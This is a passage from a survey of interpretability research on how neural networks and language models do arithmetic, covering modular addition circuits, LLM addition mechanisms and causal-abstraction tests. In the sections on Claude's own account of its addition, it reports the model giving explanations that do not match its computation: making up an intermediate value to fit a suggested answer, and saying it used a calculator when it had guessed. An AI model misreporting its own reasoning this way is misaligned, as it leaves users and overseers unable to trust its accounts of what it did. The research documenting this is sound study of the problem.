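Zhong and colleagues used this difference to classify networks automatically. Their "distance irrelevance" is high if the correct answer's score doesn't depend on how far apart the two inputs are. It was 0.85 for their example clock network and 0.17 for their example pizza network. Their "gradient symmetricity" measures how similarly the output responds to small changes in each input. It was 33% for the clock and 99% for the pizza. When they reduced the pizza network to a single circle, the pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in its outputs and the clock formula about 75%.

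Zhong and colleagues then varied the attention in small steps between constant and ordinary. Networks switched fairly sharply from pizza to clock, and wider networks needed more ordinary attention before they switched. But only 34% of the one-layer networks that learned the task passed a strict test for arranging the numbers in circles, and at most 12% of the deeper ones did. The others arranged the numbers along lines or more complicated curves. The researchers didn't work out how these networks add, so neither the pizza nor the clock was an established account of most of the accurate networks.

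### How the middle layer doubles an angle

Zhong and colleagues had checked that the middle layer of a pizza network doubles angles by running it on every input. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, explained how it does so. Each neuron has its own phase $\phi$, a shift added to the half-angle $w(a+b)/2$. The neuron applies ReLU to the cosine of the result and passes this on to the outputs as a wave with the phase $2\phi$. If there are many neurons with evenly spread phases, adding their contributions approximates an integral:

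$$\int_{-\pi}^{\pi} \text{ReLU}\!\left[\cos\!\left(\tfrac{w(a+b)}{2} + \phi\right)\right]\cos(wc + 2\phi)\,d\phi = \tfrac{2}{3}\cos(w(a+b-c)).$$

The sum works like estimating the area under a curve with rectangles, one for each neuron. For the correct answer, the exact value is 0.67. Eight neurons with evenly spaced phases give estimates between 0.60 and 0.79, depending on the inputs, and 16 give estimates between 0.65 and 0.69.

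In the network Yip and colleagues studied most closely, the sum differed from the integral by 3% to 5%. They also calculated an upper limit on this error, between 48% and 70%, from the weights alone, without trying every pair of numbers. This limit is low enough to show that the explanation removes some of the need to test every input. The gap between 5% and 70% is a rough measure of what they still didn't understand, mainly how unevenly spaced neurons compensate for one another. They repeated the analysis on 151 networks with different starting weights. In 100 of these, every neuron had the same main frequency in its input and output, and 78 of the 100 clearly showed the doubled phase at every frequency.

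They also found that the clock formula explained 98% of the variation in their pizza network's outputs, while the pizza formula explained 86%. Most neurons also respond weakly at twice their main frequency, which strengthens the correct answer for the pairs of inputs that the pizza algorithm handles badly. Zhong and colleagues had noticed extra circles of this kind but thought they mattered little to the final predictions. A network can therefore use the pizza algorithm and still produce outputs that fit the clock formula better.

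### An approximate remainder theorem

In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues argued that clocks and pizzas are versions of one algorithm based on the Chinese remainder theorem, which breaks a sum into smaller ones.

Suppose the task is to add 40 and 61 modulo 91, which is 7 × 13. Both numbers leave a remainder of 5 when divided by 7, so their sum leaves 3. When divided by 13, they leave 1 and 9, so their sum leaves 10. The only number from 0 to 90 that leaves 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13 is 10. Direct calculation gives the same answer, since 101 − 91 = 10. The Chinese remainder theorem guarantees exactly one such number whenever the smaller moduli have no common factor greater than 1.

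This can't work exactly for 59 or 113, which are prime, but a neuron can still sort numbers into approximate groups. Modulo 66, a neuron that responds to the number $a$ with $\cos(2\pi \cdot 11a/66)$ gives the same response to all multiples of 6. Modulo 67, the response of a neuron with the same frequency is 1 for 0, 0.996 for 6, 0.98 for 12 and 0.96 for 18, but only 0.51 for 1. A coset here is a set of numbers that leave the same remainder when divided by, for example, 6, so McCracken and colleagues call these looser groups approximate cosets. The network narrows down the answer roughly with each frequency and identifies it by combining several.

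They proved that the number of frequencies a network needs grows only with the logarithm of the modulus. By their formula, if the modulus is 113 and the network uses four random frequencies, there is at least an even chance that the correct answer leads every other answer by more than a tenth of its own score. For a modulus 10,000 times larger, 12 frequencies would be enough to guarantee the same odds.

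McCracken and colleagues trained clock and pizza transformers and plain feedforward networks, with one to four layers. The number of frequencies grew logarithmically, as predicted. Networks trained modulo 66 tended to use frequencies that divide 66, which give exact groups. When the researchers replaced the neurons' inputs with fitted waves, the networks stayed accurate across a wide range of training settings. Nanda and colleagues had fitted neurons' activations with products of waves, but McCracken and colleagues found that the input to a first-layer neuron, before ReLU, is usually just one wave in $a$ plus one in $b$. Later layers of the transformers often needed more complicated waves.

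Their theorem that neurons respond to approximate cosets is weaker support than these experiments. Any wave is high at its peak and at numbers a few steps away, so the theorem follows almost directly from the definition, as they acknowledge. The substantial finding is that so many different networks learn waves.

### The level at which the networks agree

McCracken and colleagues discuss Marr only in an appendix. There they place their approximate remainder theorem at his "computational-level", but say they use his levels as a "retrospective lens" and not formally in the main analysis. In the main text they call the theorem an abstract algorithm and compare it to a standard graph-search method that programmers can implement with different data structures.

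That comparison fits Marr's algorithmic level better. At the computational level, all the accurate networks agree because they all add modulo $p$. A table that listed every answer would also add modulo $p$, but without using frequencies or approximate groups. The remainder theorem describes how a network represents numbers and combines partial results, so it outlines an algorithm. The clock and the pizza add detail to that outline, and they may still differ in those details.

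Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, argued later the same year that they don't. They examined the inputs to the middle-layer neurons in a clock network and a pizza network that Zhong and colleagues had released. In both, the pairs of numbers formed a flat disc, the shape that results from adding points on a circle. Neurons in both also responded most strongly when the two numbers were close together on the circle, which Zhong and colleagues had considered a sign of the pizza. Hundreds of newly trained networks gave similar results. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues concluded that the clock is possible in theory but "does not occur naturally in practice".

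This is good evidence that the two designs share an intermediate step, but Zhong and colleagues had measured the outputs. Yip and colleagues help reconcile the results by showing that a pizza network can produce a score that barely depends on distance. Gradient symmetricity is also a doubtful test. Constant attention weights both numbers equally by design, so a pizza network's symmetry is largely built in, and ordinary attention can break the symmetry without multiplying cosines.

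The clock and the pizza are therefore no longer a secure example of similar networks computing one function by different procedures. Grokking is a better example, because Nanda and colleagues' network answers the training pairs correctly from memory early in training and later gives the same answers by adding angles. A network's design also affects the representation it learns. When Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues fed the two numbers to a feedforward network side by side, without adding them first, its middle layer formed a doughnut-shaped surface instead of a disc. They count this as a variant of the same solution, because flattening the doughnut gives the disc.

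### False peaks and a change of coordinates

A more exact account of how the neurons' contributions add up came from He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*. They trained networks with 512 neurons and no attention on addition modulo 23. All 11 frequencies appeared, and the phases were spread almost evenly. To make the mathematics easier, they replaced ReLU with squaring. Each neuron then contributes some terms that depend on its phase, which cancel when the phases are even, and one that doesn't:

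$$\cos^2\!\left(\tfrac{w(a-b)}{2}\right)\cos(w(a+b-c)) = \tfrac12\cos(w(a+b-c)) + \tfrac14\cos(w(2a-c)) + \tfrac14\cos(w(2b-c)).$$

The first term on the right raises the score of the correct answer, but the other two raise the scores of $2a$ and $2b$. Adding more frequencies doesn't remove these false peaks. For 5 + 4 modulo 23, He and colleagues' formula gives scores proportional to 10.5 for 9, 4.75 for 8 and 10, and −1 for every other number. The correct answer scores highest, but exact addition gives no reason for 8 and 10 to score above the other wrong answers. The approximation view predicts systematic deviations like this.

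He and colleagues justified the switch to squaring by training a network with ReLU, then changing the activation function without retraining. The network still got every sum right with squares or absolute values, but its accuracy fell to about 4%, roughly chance, with cubes, which turn opposite inputs into opposite outputs. They also explained how a neuron acquires its frequency. It starts with a random mixture of all frequencies, and the one that is strongest and best aligned between the two layers of weights grows fastest and comes to dominate.

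Nguyen (2026), in *The Discrete-Log Clock*, extended the clock to multiplication. In 2024, other researchers had reported that networks trained on modular multiplication use all frequencies, without the sparse pattern that addition produces. Nguyen found that this came from listing the numbers in the wrong order. Modulo 7, every number from 1 to 6 is a power of 3:

| Power of 3 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
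|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Result modulo 7 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 6 | 4 | 5 |

To multiply 6 by 4 modulo 7, one can write both numbers as powers of 3 and add their exponents, 3 + 4 = 7, which is 1 modulo 6. The answer is 3¹ = 3, which is also the remainder when 24 is divided by 7. If an analyst orders the numbers by exponent, multiplication becomes addition on a circle. So when researchers fail to find a short description of a network, as Weiss and colleagues did with email addresses, they may be using the wrong coordinates.

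### Does the success carry over to larger networks?

These networks are about as easy to study as a researcher could hope for, because the task was fully understood in advance, a computer can try every possible input, and the mathematics of waves was already available. Every account since 2023 has kept the circles and frequencies, but researchers have repeatedly revised their explanations of how the networks get from the circles to the answer. McCracken and colleagues still couldn't explain why networks that learn their own number representations use only a few frequencies, while one-layer networks without learned representations use all of them.

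The results support the idea that training can produce a mechanism with a short, accurate description, and that interventions can confirm the description. They are much weaker evidence that researchers could find such descriptions throughout a large model. Nanda and colleagues cautioned that their analysis took a lot of manual work, and that larger models use more and bigger circuits for much harder tasks. Nobody can test a language model on every input, so upper limits on error calculated from the weights, like those of Yip and colleagues, would matter far more for language models. Even for one small layer, the limits Yip and colleagues calculated were about ten times larger than the actual error.

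Networks trained on more than arithmetic can also learn compact arithmetic mechanisms. According to *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026), the language model Llama-3.1-8B uses the same base-10 addition mechanism for ordinary sums, months and days of the week.

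## Arithmetic in large language models

A language model learns arithmetic from ordinary text. When it correctly completes "36+59=", it might be using a procedure such as the schoolbook method of adding the ones, carrying, and adding the tens, or it might have memorised the answer, or be doing something in between. Three research groups examined the insides of language models to find out, and each gave a different description.

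### Neurons that respond to simple patterns

*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) studies addition, subtraction, multiplication and division in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and two sizes of Llama 3. It examines Llama3-8B most closely. That model represents each whole number up to 1,000 as a single token, so it produces the answer to "226 − 68 =" in one step.

They used activation patching to find the parts of the model that matter for arithmetic. A few attention heads copy the numbers and the operator to the final position, where feed-forward layers in the second half of the model produce the answer. When they replaced every activation outside this circuit with its average, the model kept 96% of its performance by their measure. About 200 neurons in each of these feed-forward layers, or 1.5%, were enough to produce correct answers.

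Most of these neurons respond to a pattern a person can name. One is most active for subtractions with a result between 150 and 180, and raises the scores of the tokens for those numbers. Others respond when the result leaves a certain remainder, or when one of the inputs is even. Nikankin and colleagues call such rules heuristics. They counted a neuron as following a heuristic if the problems it responded to most strongly overlapped by more than 60% with the problems the heuristic covers. By this measure, 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation followed a heuristic.

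Four hypothetical neurons show how such rules could produce 95 for 36 + 59. Each neuron adds 1 to the score of every answer that fits its pattern.

| Candidate answer | 80 to 99 | 93 to 107 | Odd | Ends in 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 85 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 93 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| 94 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 95 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| 105 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |

No single neuron picks out 95. The number 95 would still have the highest score without the "odd" neuron, because every number that ends in 5 is odd. The real heuristics seem to overlap in the same way. When Nikankin and colleagues switched off all the neurons for one heuristic, accuracy on the problems it covers fell from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points. Accuracy on other problems usually fell by less.

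They also used the numbers in a problem to predict which neurons the model would need to solve it. Switching off 25 of these per layer in Pythia-6.9B reduced its accuracy almost to zero, while switching off randomly chosen important neurons reduced it much less. This is good evidence that the labels capture something the model uses. The description explains mistakes less well. Problems that Llama3-8B got wrong had more matching heuristic neurons on average than problems it got right, and the matching neurons favoured the correct answer only slightly less when the model was wrong.

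### Numbers on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, started from how a model represents a number. They gave GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B all 10,000 additions of two numbers from 0 to 99, and the models got 80.5%, 77.2% and 98.0% of them right. They found that a model's vector for the number $a$ is approximately

$$\mathbf{h}(a) = \mathbf{C}\left[a,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_1},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_1},\ \ldots,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_4},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_4}\right]^T,$$

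where the periods $T$ are 2, 5, 10 and 100, and the matrix $\mathbf{C}$ converts these nine quantities into the model's own coordinates. One circle combined with a straight line makes a helix, like a spiral staircase. Here four circles share one line.

Kantamneni and Tegmark propose that the models add by rotation, as in the clock method for modular addition. For 36 + 59, the angles are as follows:

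| Period | Angle of 36 | Angle of 59 | Sum of angles | Whole numbers at that angle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0° | 180° | 180° | Odd numbers |
| 5 | 72° | 288° | 0° | Multiples of 5 |
| 10 | 216° | 324° | 180° | Numbers ending in 5 |
| 100 | 129.6° | 212.4° | 342° | 95, 195 and so on |

As in modular addition, the shorter periods help separate neighbours such as 94 and 95, which are only 3.6° apart on the circle with period 100. 95 and 195 have the same angle on all four circles, so the model needs the line to separate them.

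To test whether GPT-J uses the helix, the researchers changed the first number in a problem and then inserted the helix's fitted vector for the original number. This raised the score of the original answer by up to 7.21. Inserting the model's actual vector raised it by up to 8.34, and inserting a vector from a polynomial fit with as many terms raised it by up to 3.09. A helix fitted to the numbers in a random order had no such effect, so the formula's flexibility alone doesn't explain the result.

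In GPT-J, attention heads copy the helices for the two numbers to the last token, mostly in layers 9 to 14. Feed-forward layers 14 to 18 build a helix for the sum, and later layers convert it into an answer. Kantamneni and Tegmark replaced the inputs to the most important 1% of neurons with fitted waves, which preserved about 75% of the performance achieved with the real inputs.

Kantamneni and Tegmark couldn't isolate how layers 14 to 18 combine the two helices, the same step researchers disagreed about in the small networks trained on modular addition. The helix for the sum also had less effect in Llama3.1-8B, the most accurate of the three models, and they accept that rotation may be only one of several methods a model uses at once. For dividing by 5 and multiplying by 1.5, the helix did worse than a general-purpose summary of the vectors with the same number of dimensions, so these tasks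 probably depend on something else as well.

### Two paths in Claude 3.5 Haiku

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic studied how the company's commercial model Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. A single neuron in such a model often responds to several unrelated things, so the researchers trained a substitute network whose units, called features, are easier to interpret. They then traced how the active features affect one another.

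They found two main paths for computing 36 + 59. One estimates the size of the answer: features for "near 36" and "near 60" activate a feature for "the sum is near 92". The other works out the last digit. Features for numbers ending in 6 and 9 activate a feature for that combination, which leads to "the sum ends in 5". The closest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, so the two paths together give 95. Any estimate between 90 and 100 would give the same result. The schoolbook method adds 6 and 9 to get 15, then carries the 1 to get 3 + 5 + 1 = 9 in the tens place. The traced paths contain no separate step for the carry.

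Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, tested these paths by reversing the sign of chosen features in Claude. Reversing "ends in 6" disrupted the last-digit path but left the size estimate mostly intact, and the answer became 98, as if Claude had added 9 to 9. If the same pattern held, reversing "ends in 9" would have given 92, from 6 + 6, but it gave 91. Ameisen and colleagues advise against drawing much from the particular digits. The experiment is much stronger evidence that the two paths are separate than it is for any explanation of how a disrupted path produces its answer.

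The feature for 6 + 9 also becomes active in texts without a plus sign, such as a list of references that cites volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. Adding 36 to 1959, the year before the journal's founding, gives the volume's year, 1995. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the feature with the one for 9 + 9, Claude's predicted year changed to 1998. Claude therefore has a reusable addition step, not just a memorised answer to one sum.

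### What the substitute network leaves out

The substitute network replaces Claude's feed-forward layers with 30 million features. The researchers trained the features to reproduce each layer's output while keeping few of them active, about 235 per token on average. The reproduced outputs have an average error of 21.7% on the researchers' normalised scale.

For each prompt, they add an error term to make up the difference. Suppose one number in a layer's output is 10 and the active features produce 8. The error term supplies the other 2, so later layers receive the correct input and the final output matches Claude's exactly. An analyst can trace what produced the 8 but not where the 2 came from. Because the error terms guarantee the exact match, it is not evidence for the description. Without them, the substitute for a smaller 18-layer model matched that model's most likely next token on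 only half of the test prompts, which excluded easy cases.

The method also copies Claude's attention patterns without explaining them. In a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the analysis shows Claude taking the letter "B" from the correct option, but not how it chose that option. A substitute can also produce the right activations through different computations from the original. Experiments on Claude itself help with this, but they are coarse because researchers usually change several features at once and choose the range of layers where the change has the largest effect.

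Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the method gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and say that even their successful cases capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. This estimate is informal and isn't comparable with the 96% that Nikankin and colleagues reported, which measures how much performance remains when only certain components work normally. A researcher could find those components without knowing what any of them do.

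Addition is an unusually favourable case, because researchers can check every feature on all 10,000 pairs of numbers below 100. Ameisen and colleagues still made mistakes when they had only examples from ordinary text, such as taking the feature for 6 + 9 to be a feature for any sum ending in 5. Nobody can list every request that a model should refuse, so a similar mistake about a feature involved in refusals would be harder to catch.

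### Do the three descriptions conflict?

The choice of models can't explain the difference between heuristics and the helix, since both groups studied GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B. Much of it disappears once one considers what each group described. Kantamneni and Tegmark described the vectors that neurons take in and produce, while Nikankin and colleagues described when individual neurons respond. Suppose a neuron's input is

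$$\cos\left(\frac{2\pi(a+b-5)}{10}\right).$$

This wave is 1 when the sum ends in 5, 0.81 when it ends in 4 or 6, and lower otherwise. If the neuron responds only to values above 0.9, it responds only to sums ending in 5, even though its input is a wave. Ameisen and colleagues see a similar connection in Claude, whose paths they think are essentially high- and low-precision versions of the clock method. However, they also found features that waves with these periods don't describe, such as one for numbers starting with 9.

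The accounts disagree more substantially about order. Nikankin and colleagues describe an unordered "bag" of heuristics, while in the helix account the model builds a representation of the sum before it reads off an answer. Ameisen and colleagues found that simple features in Claude feed into features for combinations such as 6 + 9, which feed into features for the sum, so they prefer the term "Graph of Heuristics". Removing heuristic neurons showed that those neurons matter, but not whether they work in stages, so those results fit either account.

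Whether a collection of heuristics is an algorithm depends on how one defines the word. "Raise the score of every answer that fits each active rule, then give the highest" is a procedure over representations, so it counts as an algorithm in Marr's sense. Nikankin and colleagues deny only that the models use a robust algorithm, one that would work for all numbers. About half a million additions have inputs and a result between 0 and 1,000, and roughly 3,200 neurons in Llama3-8B carry out most of the computation for them. A description of those neurons is far shorter than a table of answers but far longer than the schoolbook method, which takes a few lines and works for numbers of any length. The clock is also a short description, but the waves fitted to GPT-J lose about a quarter of the performance, so for these models a description that fits on a page is still less complete than a long list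 of rules.

### Claude's own account of how it added

Lindsey and colleagues also asked Claude for 36 + 59 and then asked how it had got 95. Claude answered that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. When they traced how it had produced the 95 in this conversation, they found the same kinds of features as before.

Disrupting the last-digit path left the features that supply the tens mostly intact. If the tens had depended on a carry from the ones, as in the schoolbook description, those features should have been disrupted too. Correct answers alone can't refute that description, and part of it resembles the mechanism, because Claude does combine 6 and 9 to get a last digit of 5.

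Lindsey and colleagues attribute the mismatch to how the model learned. It learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, and learned to add through whatever weight adjustments improved its predictions. Nothing in this process requires the two to agree. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, a 2026 paper, does not count a model's report about its internal state as introspective if the model merely inferred that state from reading its own outputs. Claude's explanation doesn't show that it did more than this, because anyone who saw "36+59" and "95" could have written it.

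Models might learn to explain their own computations better. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) investigates whether a model can learn to describe its own internal mechanisms more accurately than another model can. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) argues that such an advantage wouldn't show introspection in the psychological sense, since a model already works in its own internal coordinates and another model would have to learn to translate them. This dispute matters less for finding a computational description, because a model's explanation of its mechanism is a hypothesis that needs to be tested with the same interventions as a researcher's.

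A model that writes out its steps before giving an answer can use what it has written. *Making LLMs Say What They Think* (2026) describes a test of whether it does so in long multiplication. For 36 × 59, the model writes the partial products 1,800 and 324, then their total, 2,124. If an experimenter changes 324 to 334, a model that adds the partial products should answer 2,134, while one that recalls the final answer should still give 2,124.

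*Opening the Black Box* (2026), a survey of research on multi-step reasoning, concludes that models use written steps as external memory but also rely on parallel pathways and shortcuts. Claude 3.5 Haiku sometimes wrote steps that didn't produce its answer. When given a harder problem and a suggested solution, it worked backwards from the suggestion to make up an intermediate value. *Ordinary LLMs Implicitly Take Reasoning Steps* reports that, without the suggestion, the model described using a calculator when it had guessed.

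### Carrying in longer sums

Models usually write a long sum from left to right, so they have to include a carry before they write the digits that cause it. Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Addition*, studied how Qwen3-4B, a small open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, does this when it adds three ten-digit numbers. They define a "carry potential",

$$\Phi = \frac{r_1}{10} + \frac{r_2}{100} + \frac{r_3}{1000} + \cdots,$$

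where $r_1$ is the sum of the digits in the next column to the right, $r_2$ the sum in the column after that, and so on. The carry is the whole-number part of $\Phi$.

In 123 + 392 + 136, the tens add up to 14 and the ones to 11. The carry potential for the hundreds is therefore 1.4 + 0.11 = 1.51, and the carry is 1. In 157 + 218 + 324, the tens add up to 8 and the ones to 19, which gives a carry potential of 0.99 and a carry of 0. Wen and colleagues propose that the model estimates the carry potential with some random error and then rounds it down. An error of 0.02 would not change the carry in the first sum, but in the second it could turn 0.99 into 1.01, and the model would write 799 instead of 699.

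If they are right, mistakes should be most common when the carry potential is close to a whole number. They found this pattern, which the schoolbook method doesn't predict. They also trained simple programs, called probes, to read the column sum and the carry potential from the model's final layer, and corrected some of the model's mistakes by checking its chosen digit against these values. So the final layer often contains the right information even when the output is wrong. But a probe can read a quantity that the model never uses, so the pattern of mistakes is better evidence that rounding is part of the mechanism.

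Research on shorter sums also leaves the carry partly unexplained. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) found largely separate circuits for the ones, tens and hundreds, and concluded that something outside these circuits probably handles the carry. In *Addition in Four Movements* (2025), probes could read the carries in three-digit sums with nearly 100% accuracy by layer 19. But by that layer probes could also read the sum, and the carries can be calculated from the inputs and the sum, so this result doesn't show that the model used carries to reach its answer.

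Transformers can learn to represent a carry explicitly. *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable* (2026) describes a small transformer trained to multiply four-digit numbers, with a space before each digit of the answer. At each space, the network represents the carry for the next digit. According to the paper, this is consistent with the findings on large language models, because their training data never required systematic carrying. The layout of the training examples can therefore affect which description of a network's arithmetic is correct.

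The helix may not carry over from one model to another either. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) reports that language models generally represent numbers with periodic patterns, but only some arrange these patterns so that a simple linear readout can separate the numbers. The arrangement depends on the training data, architecture, tokenizer and optimizer. Finding the same periods in a new model therefore does not establish that it adds the same way.

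*Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) concludes that there is still no unified account of how language models do arithmetic. The most detailed accounts concern models released between 2021 and 2025, and several depend on the model treating a multi-digit number as one token. Gemma-2-9B instead gives each digit its own token, so it needs another mechanism to combine 3 and 6 into 36 before a representation like the helix could apply.

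## A price comparison in a language model: how many algorithms pass the test

Most research on arithmetic in language models began with patterns that researchers noticed inside a model. In *Interpretability at Scale*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023) instead began with algorithms and looked for them in Alpaca, an open language model with seven billion weights. They gave it two prices and an amount, and told it to say yes only if the amount was between the prices. Alpaca was right 85% of the time, and the researchers compared four algorithms that might explain how it did this.

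### Swapping one variable

An algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if changing the algorithm's variables affects the output in the same way as changing the corresponding parts of the network. To test this, researchers first write the algorithm as a diagram in which each variable depends on earlier ones. One candidate for the price task has a single intermediate variable, $L$, which is true if the amount is at or above the lower price:

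$$\text{amount, lower price} \to L, \qquad L,\ \text{amount, upper price} \to \text{answer}.$$

They then assign $L$ to part of the network's state, such as some of the 4,096 numbers that Alpaca holds for one token at one layer. They run Alpaca on two prompts, a base and a source, and copy the part assigned to $L$ from the source run into the base run. This swap is called an interchange intervention. The base run then continues, and they check whether Alpaca gives the answer that the algorithm gives when $L$ comes from the source and everything else comes from the base.

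Another candidate calculates the midpoint of the two prices and checks whether the amount is within half the width of the price range from it. A third stores the whole range and checks whether the amount falls inside it. All these algorithms give the same answers for ordinary prompts but different answers for swaps. Suppose the base amount is 4.00 and the base range is 2.00 to 6.00, so the answer is yes.

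| Source prompt | Source answer | Base answer after swapping $L$ | After swapping the midpoint | After swapping the range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.50, range 5.00 to 9.00 | No | Yes | No | No |
| 1.00, range 2.50 to 6.50 | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| 2.00, range 0.90 to 3.90 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

In the first row, the source amount is above its lower price, so $L$ is true and the base answer stays yes. But the source midpoint, 7.00, is too far from the base amount, at a distance of 3.00. The last four columns all differ from each other, so if the swapped part of the state held the source's final answer, the test would show that it was not $L$, the midpoint or the range.

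An algorithm's score is the share of swaps after which the network gives the answer the algorithm predicts. A score of 1 on all possible swaps would make the algorithm an exact abstraction of the network, and anything lower makes it an approximate one.

### Finding the right part of the state

A network may spread a variable over many units. Suppose a state consists of two numbers, and the network uses their difference for $L$ and their sum for something else. The base state is (3, 1) and the source state is (0, 2). Copying the source's first number into the base gives (0, 1), which changes the sum as well as the difference. To change only $L$, researchers must keep the base's sum of 4 and use the source's difference of −2, which gives (1, 3).

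The sum and the difference are coordinates along axes at 45° to the original ones. With 4,096 numbers, nobody knows the right axes in advance, so a training program has to find them. It rotates the axes, swaps some of the new coordinates, and adjusts the rotation so that Alpaca's answers match the algorithm's more often. Alpaca's weights don't change. The rotation alone contains 4,096², or about 16.8 million, adjustable numbers. The program also learns how many coordinates the variable needs. In successful runs, it needed 5% to 10% of them.

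A rotation is a simple linear mapping that can find a variable lying along any direction, however many units contribute to it. Other linear mappings can also stretch the axes or change the angles between them, but no linear mapping can bend them. If a network stored a variable as an angle around a circle, a linear mapping could isolate the plane of the circle, but none of the resulting coordinates would equal the angle.

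### What Alpaca's scores favour

Wu and colleagues searched seven of Alpaca's 32 layers, at every token from the amount to the end of the prompt. The table gives the best score for each algorithm and the approximate score of a random rotation.

| Intermediate variables | Best score | Random rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Amount at or above the lower price ($L$) | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| $L$, and amount at or below the upper price | 0.86 | 0.50 |
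| Midpoint of the prices | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Whole price range | 0.72 | 0.60 |

The first score is higher than Alpaca's own accuracy of 0.85, which can happen because a swap sometimes puts the model in a better state to answer. The boundary checks were easiest to find shortly after the amount in the prompt, around layer 10, and later at the prompt's last token.

These results clearly favour the two algorithms that check boundaries. The two are largely compatible, since both use $L$ and the second only adds a variable for the upper price. The evidence against the midpoint and the range is weaker, because a low score might only mean that the training program failed to find the right rotation. Wu and colleagues also acknowledge that the method could miss a variable that the model encodes nonlinearly, and that even a perfect score wouldn't rule out other correct algorithms.

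### A mapping that does the work itself

Allowing nonlinear mappings might seem to make the search more thorough. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that it makes the test worthless if the mapping can be as complicated as one likes. Any algorithm for a task then passes perfectly on any network that meets five conditions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as all finite texts are.
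- Different inputs produce different states at every layer, so the network never loses information about its input.
- At every layer, each possible output has some state that leads to it.
- The network has room for the algorithm's variables in the right order, with at least one unit to spare in each layer.
- The network solves the task.

The midpoint algorithm shows why the theorem holds. Every prompt has its own state, so a mapping can identify the prompt from the state, calculate the midpoint, and put it in one coordinate. The remaining coordinates still identify the prompt. A swap produces a combination such as "midpoint 7.00, with everything else from a prompt whose midpoint is 4.00". No real prompt produces this combination, so the mapping can translate it back into any state, including one that makes the network output "no". The mapping therefore compares the amount with the midpoint,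 and the network only reads out the result. Chalmers's device that recorded all its inputs passed his test for a similar reason.

If the other conditions hold, the midpoint algorithm could therefore score perfectly on the prompts Alpaca answers correctly. Wu and colleagues' comparison depends on their decision to allow only rotations.

The theorem establishes that a suitable mapping exists, but not that anyone can find it. Sutter and colleagues therefore trained mappings that were small neural networks whose calculations could run backwards. They tested these mappings on Pythia, a family of open language models, using sentences that introduce two people, such as Juana and Kristi, and stop just before naming the person Kristi gave something to. The correct next word is "Juana". The algorithm's one variable records whether the giver is the first or the second person named.

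With the flexible mappings, this algorithm scored 100% on untrained Pythia models with random weights, which couldn't do the task. The theorem covers only networks that solve the task, so the experiment is in one way more worrying than the proof. The researchers also matched the algorithm, less accurately, to the two smallest trained models, which never learn the task. Rotations gave more sensible results, and in the largest model tested, with 410 million weights, their score rose roughly in step with the model's accuracy.

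Flexible mappings didn't always succeed. In another task, a small network received two pairs of items and had to decide whether the items matched in both pairs or in neither. One algorithm for this task copies the first item into a variable. It scored about 50% with every kind of mapping, although the theorem implies that a perfect mapping exists. Sutter and colleagues think their mapping network was too small to find it.

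### Thousands of explanations for exclusive or

A network can have many explanations even without flexible mappings. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three units each to compute exclusive or. The network was small enough for them to search its possible explanations almost exhaustively.

They first looked for circuits, parts of the network that still give every correct answer when the rest is removed, and found 85. They then labelled the units in each circuit with logic gates wherever the labels fitted the activations. Suppose a unit's activation is 0, 1 or 2 when none, one or both of its inputs are on. The unit is an "or" gate if activations of 1 and 2 both count as "on", and an "and" gate if only 2 does. Both labels can fit if other units keep the distinctions that the output needs. Each circuit had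 an average of 535.8 consistent sets of labels, which makes about 45,500 in total.

Like Wu and colleagues, they also worked in the other direction, starting with two algorithms for exclusive or and assigning each algorithm's variables to groups of units. They found 159 assignments that passed every swap, including some for each algorithm. This smaller number is the more serious problem because these assignments also had to predict the effects of interventions, while the labels on the circuits only had to fit the network's activations. But most of the 159 assignments place one of the same two algorithms on different units, so they don't count as 159 different algorithms.

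Méloux and colleagues repeated the search on networks trained to compute various logic gates. As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of labelled circuits per network rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of successful assignments from 8 to 3,700. These medians leave out networks where the search found nothing. Under 2% of the networks had exactly one successful assignment. Training a network on several gates at once reduced the numbers, though only up to four gates. Language models are much larger than these networks but have far more to learn, so these trends don't indicate how many explanations a language model has.

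Evidence from larger networks is less complete, because nobody can list all their possible explanations. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) concludes that the problem appears to persist in Pythia models with up to 1.4 billion weights. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) avoids the difficulty of searching a whole network by testing every subset of a small group of neurons in language models from three families. Alternative circuits were common when a model's confidence in its answer was low, and less common when it was high.

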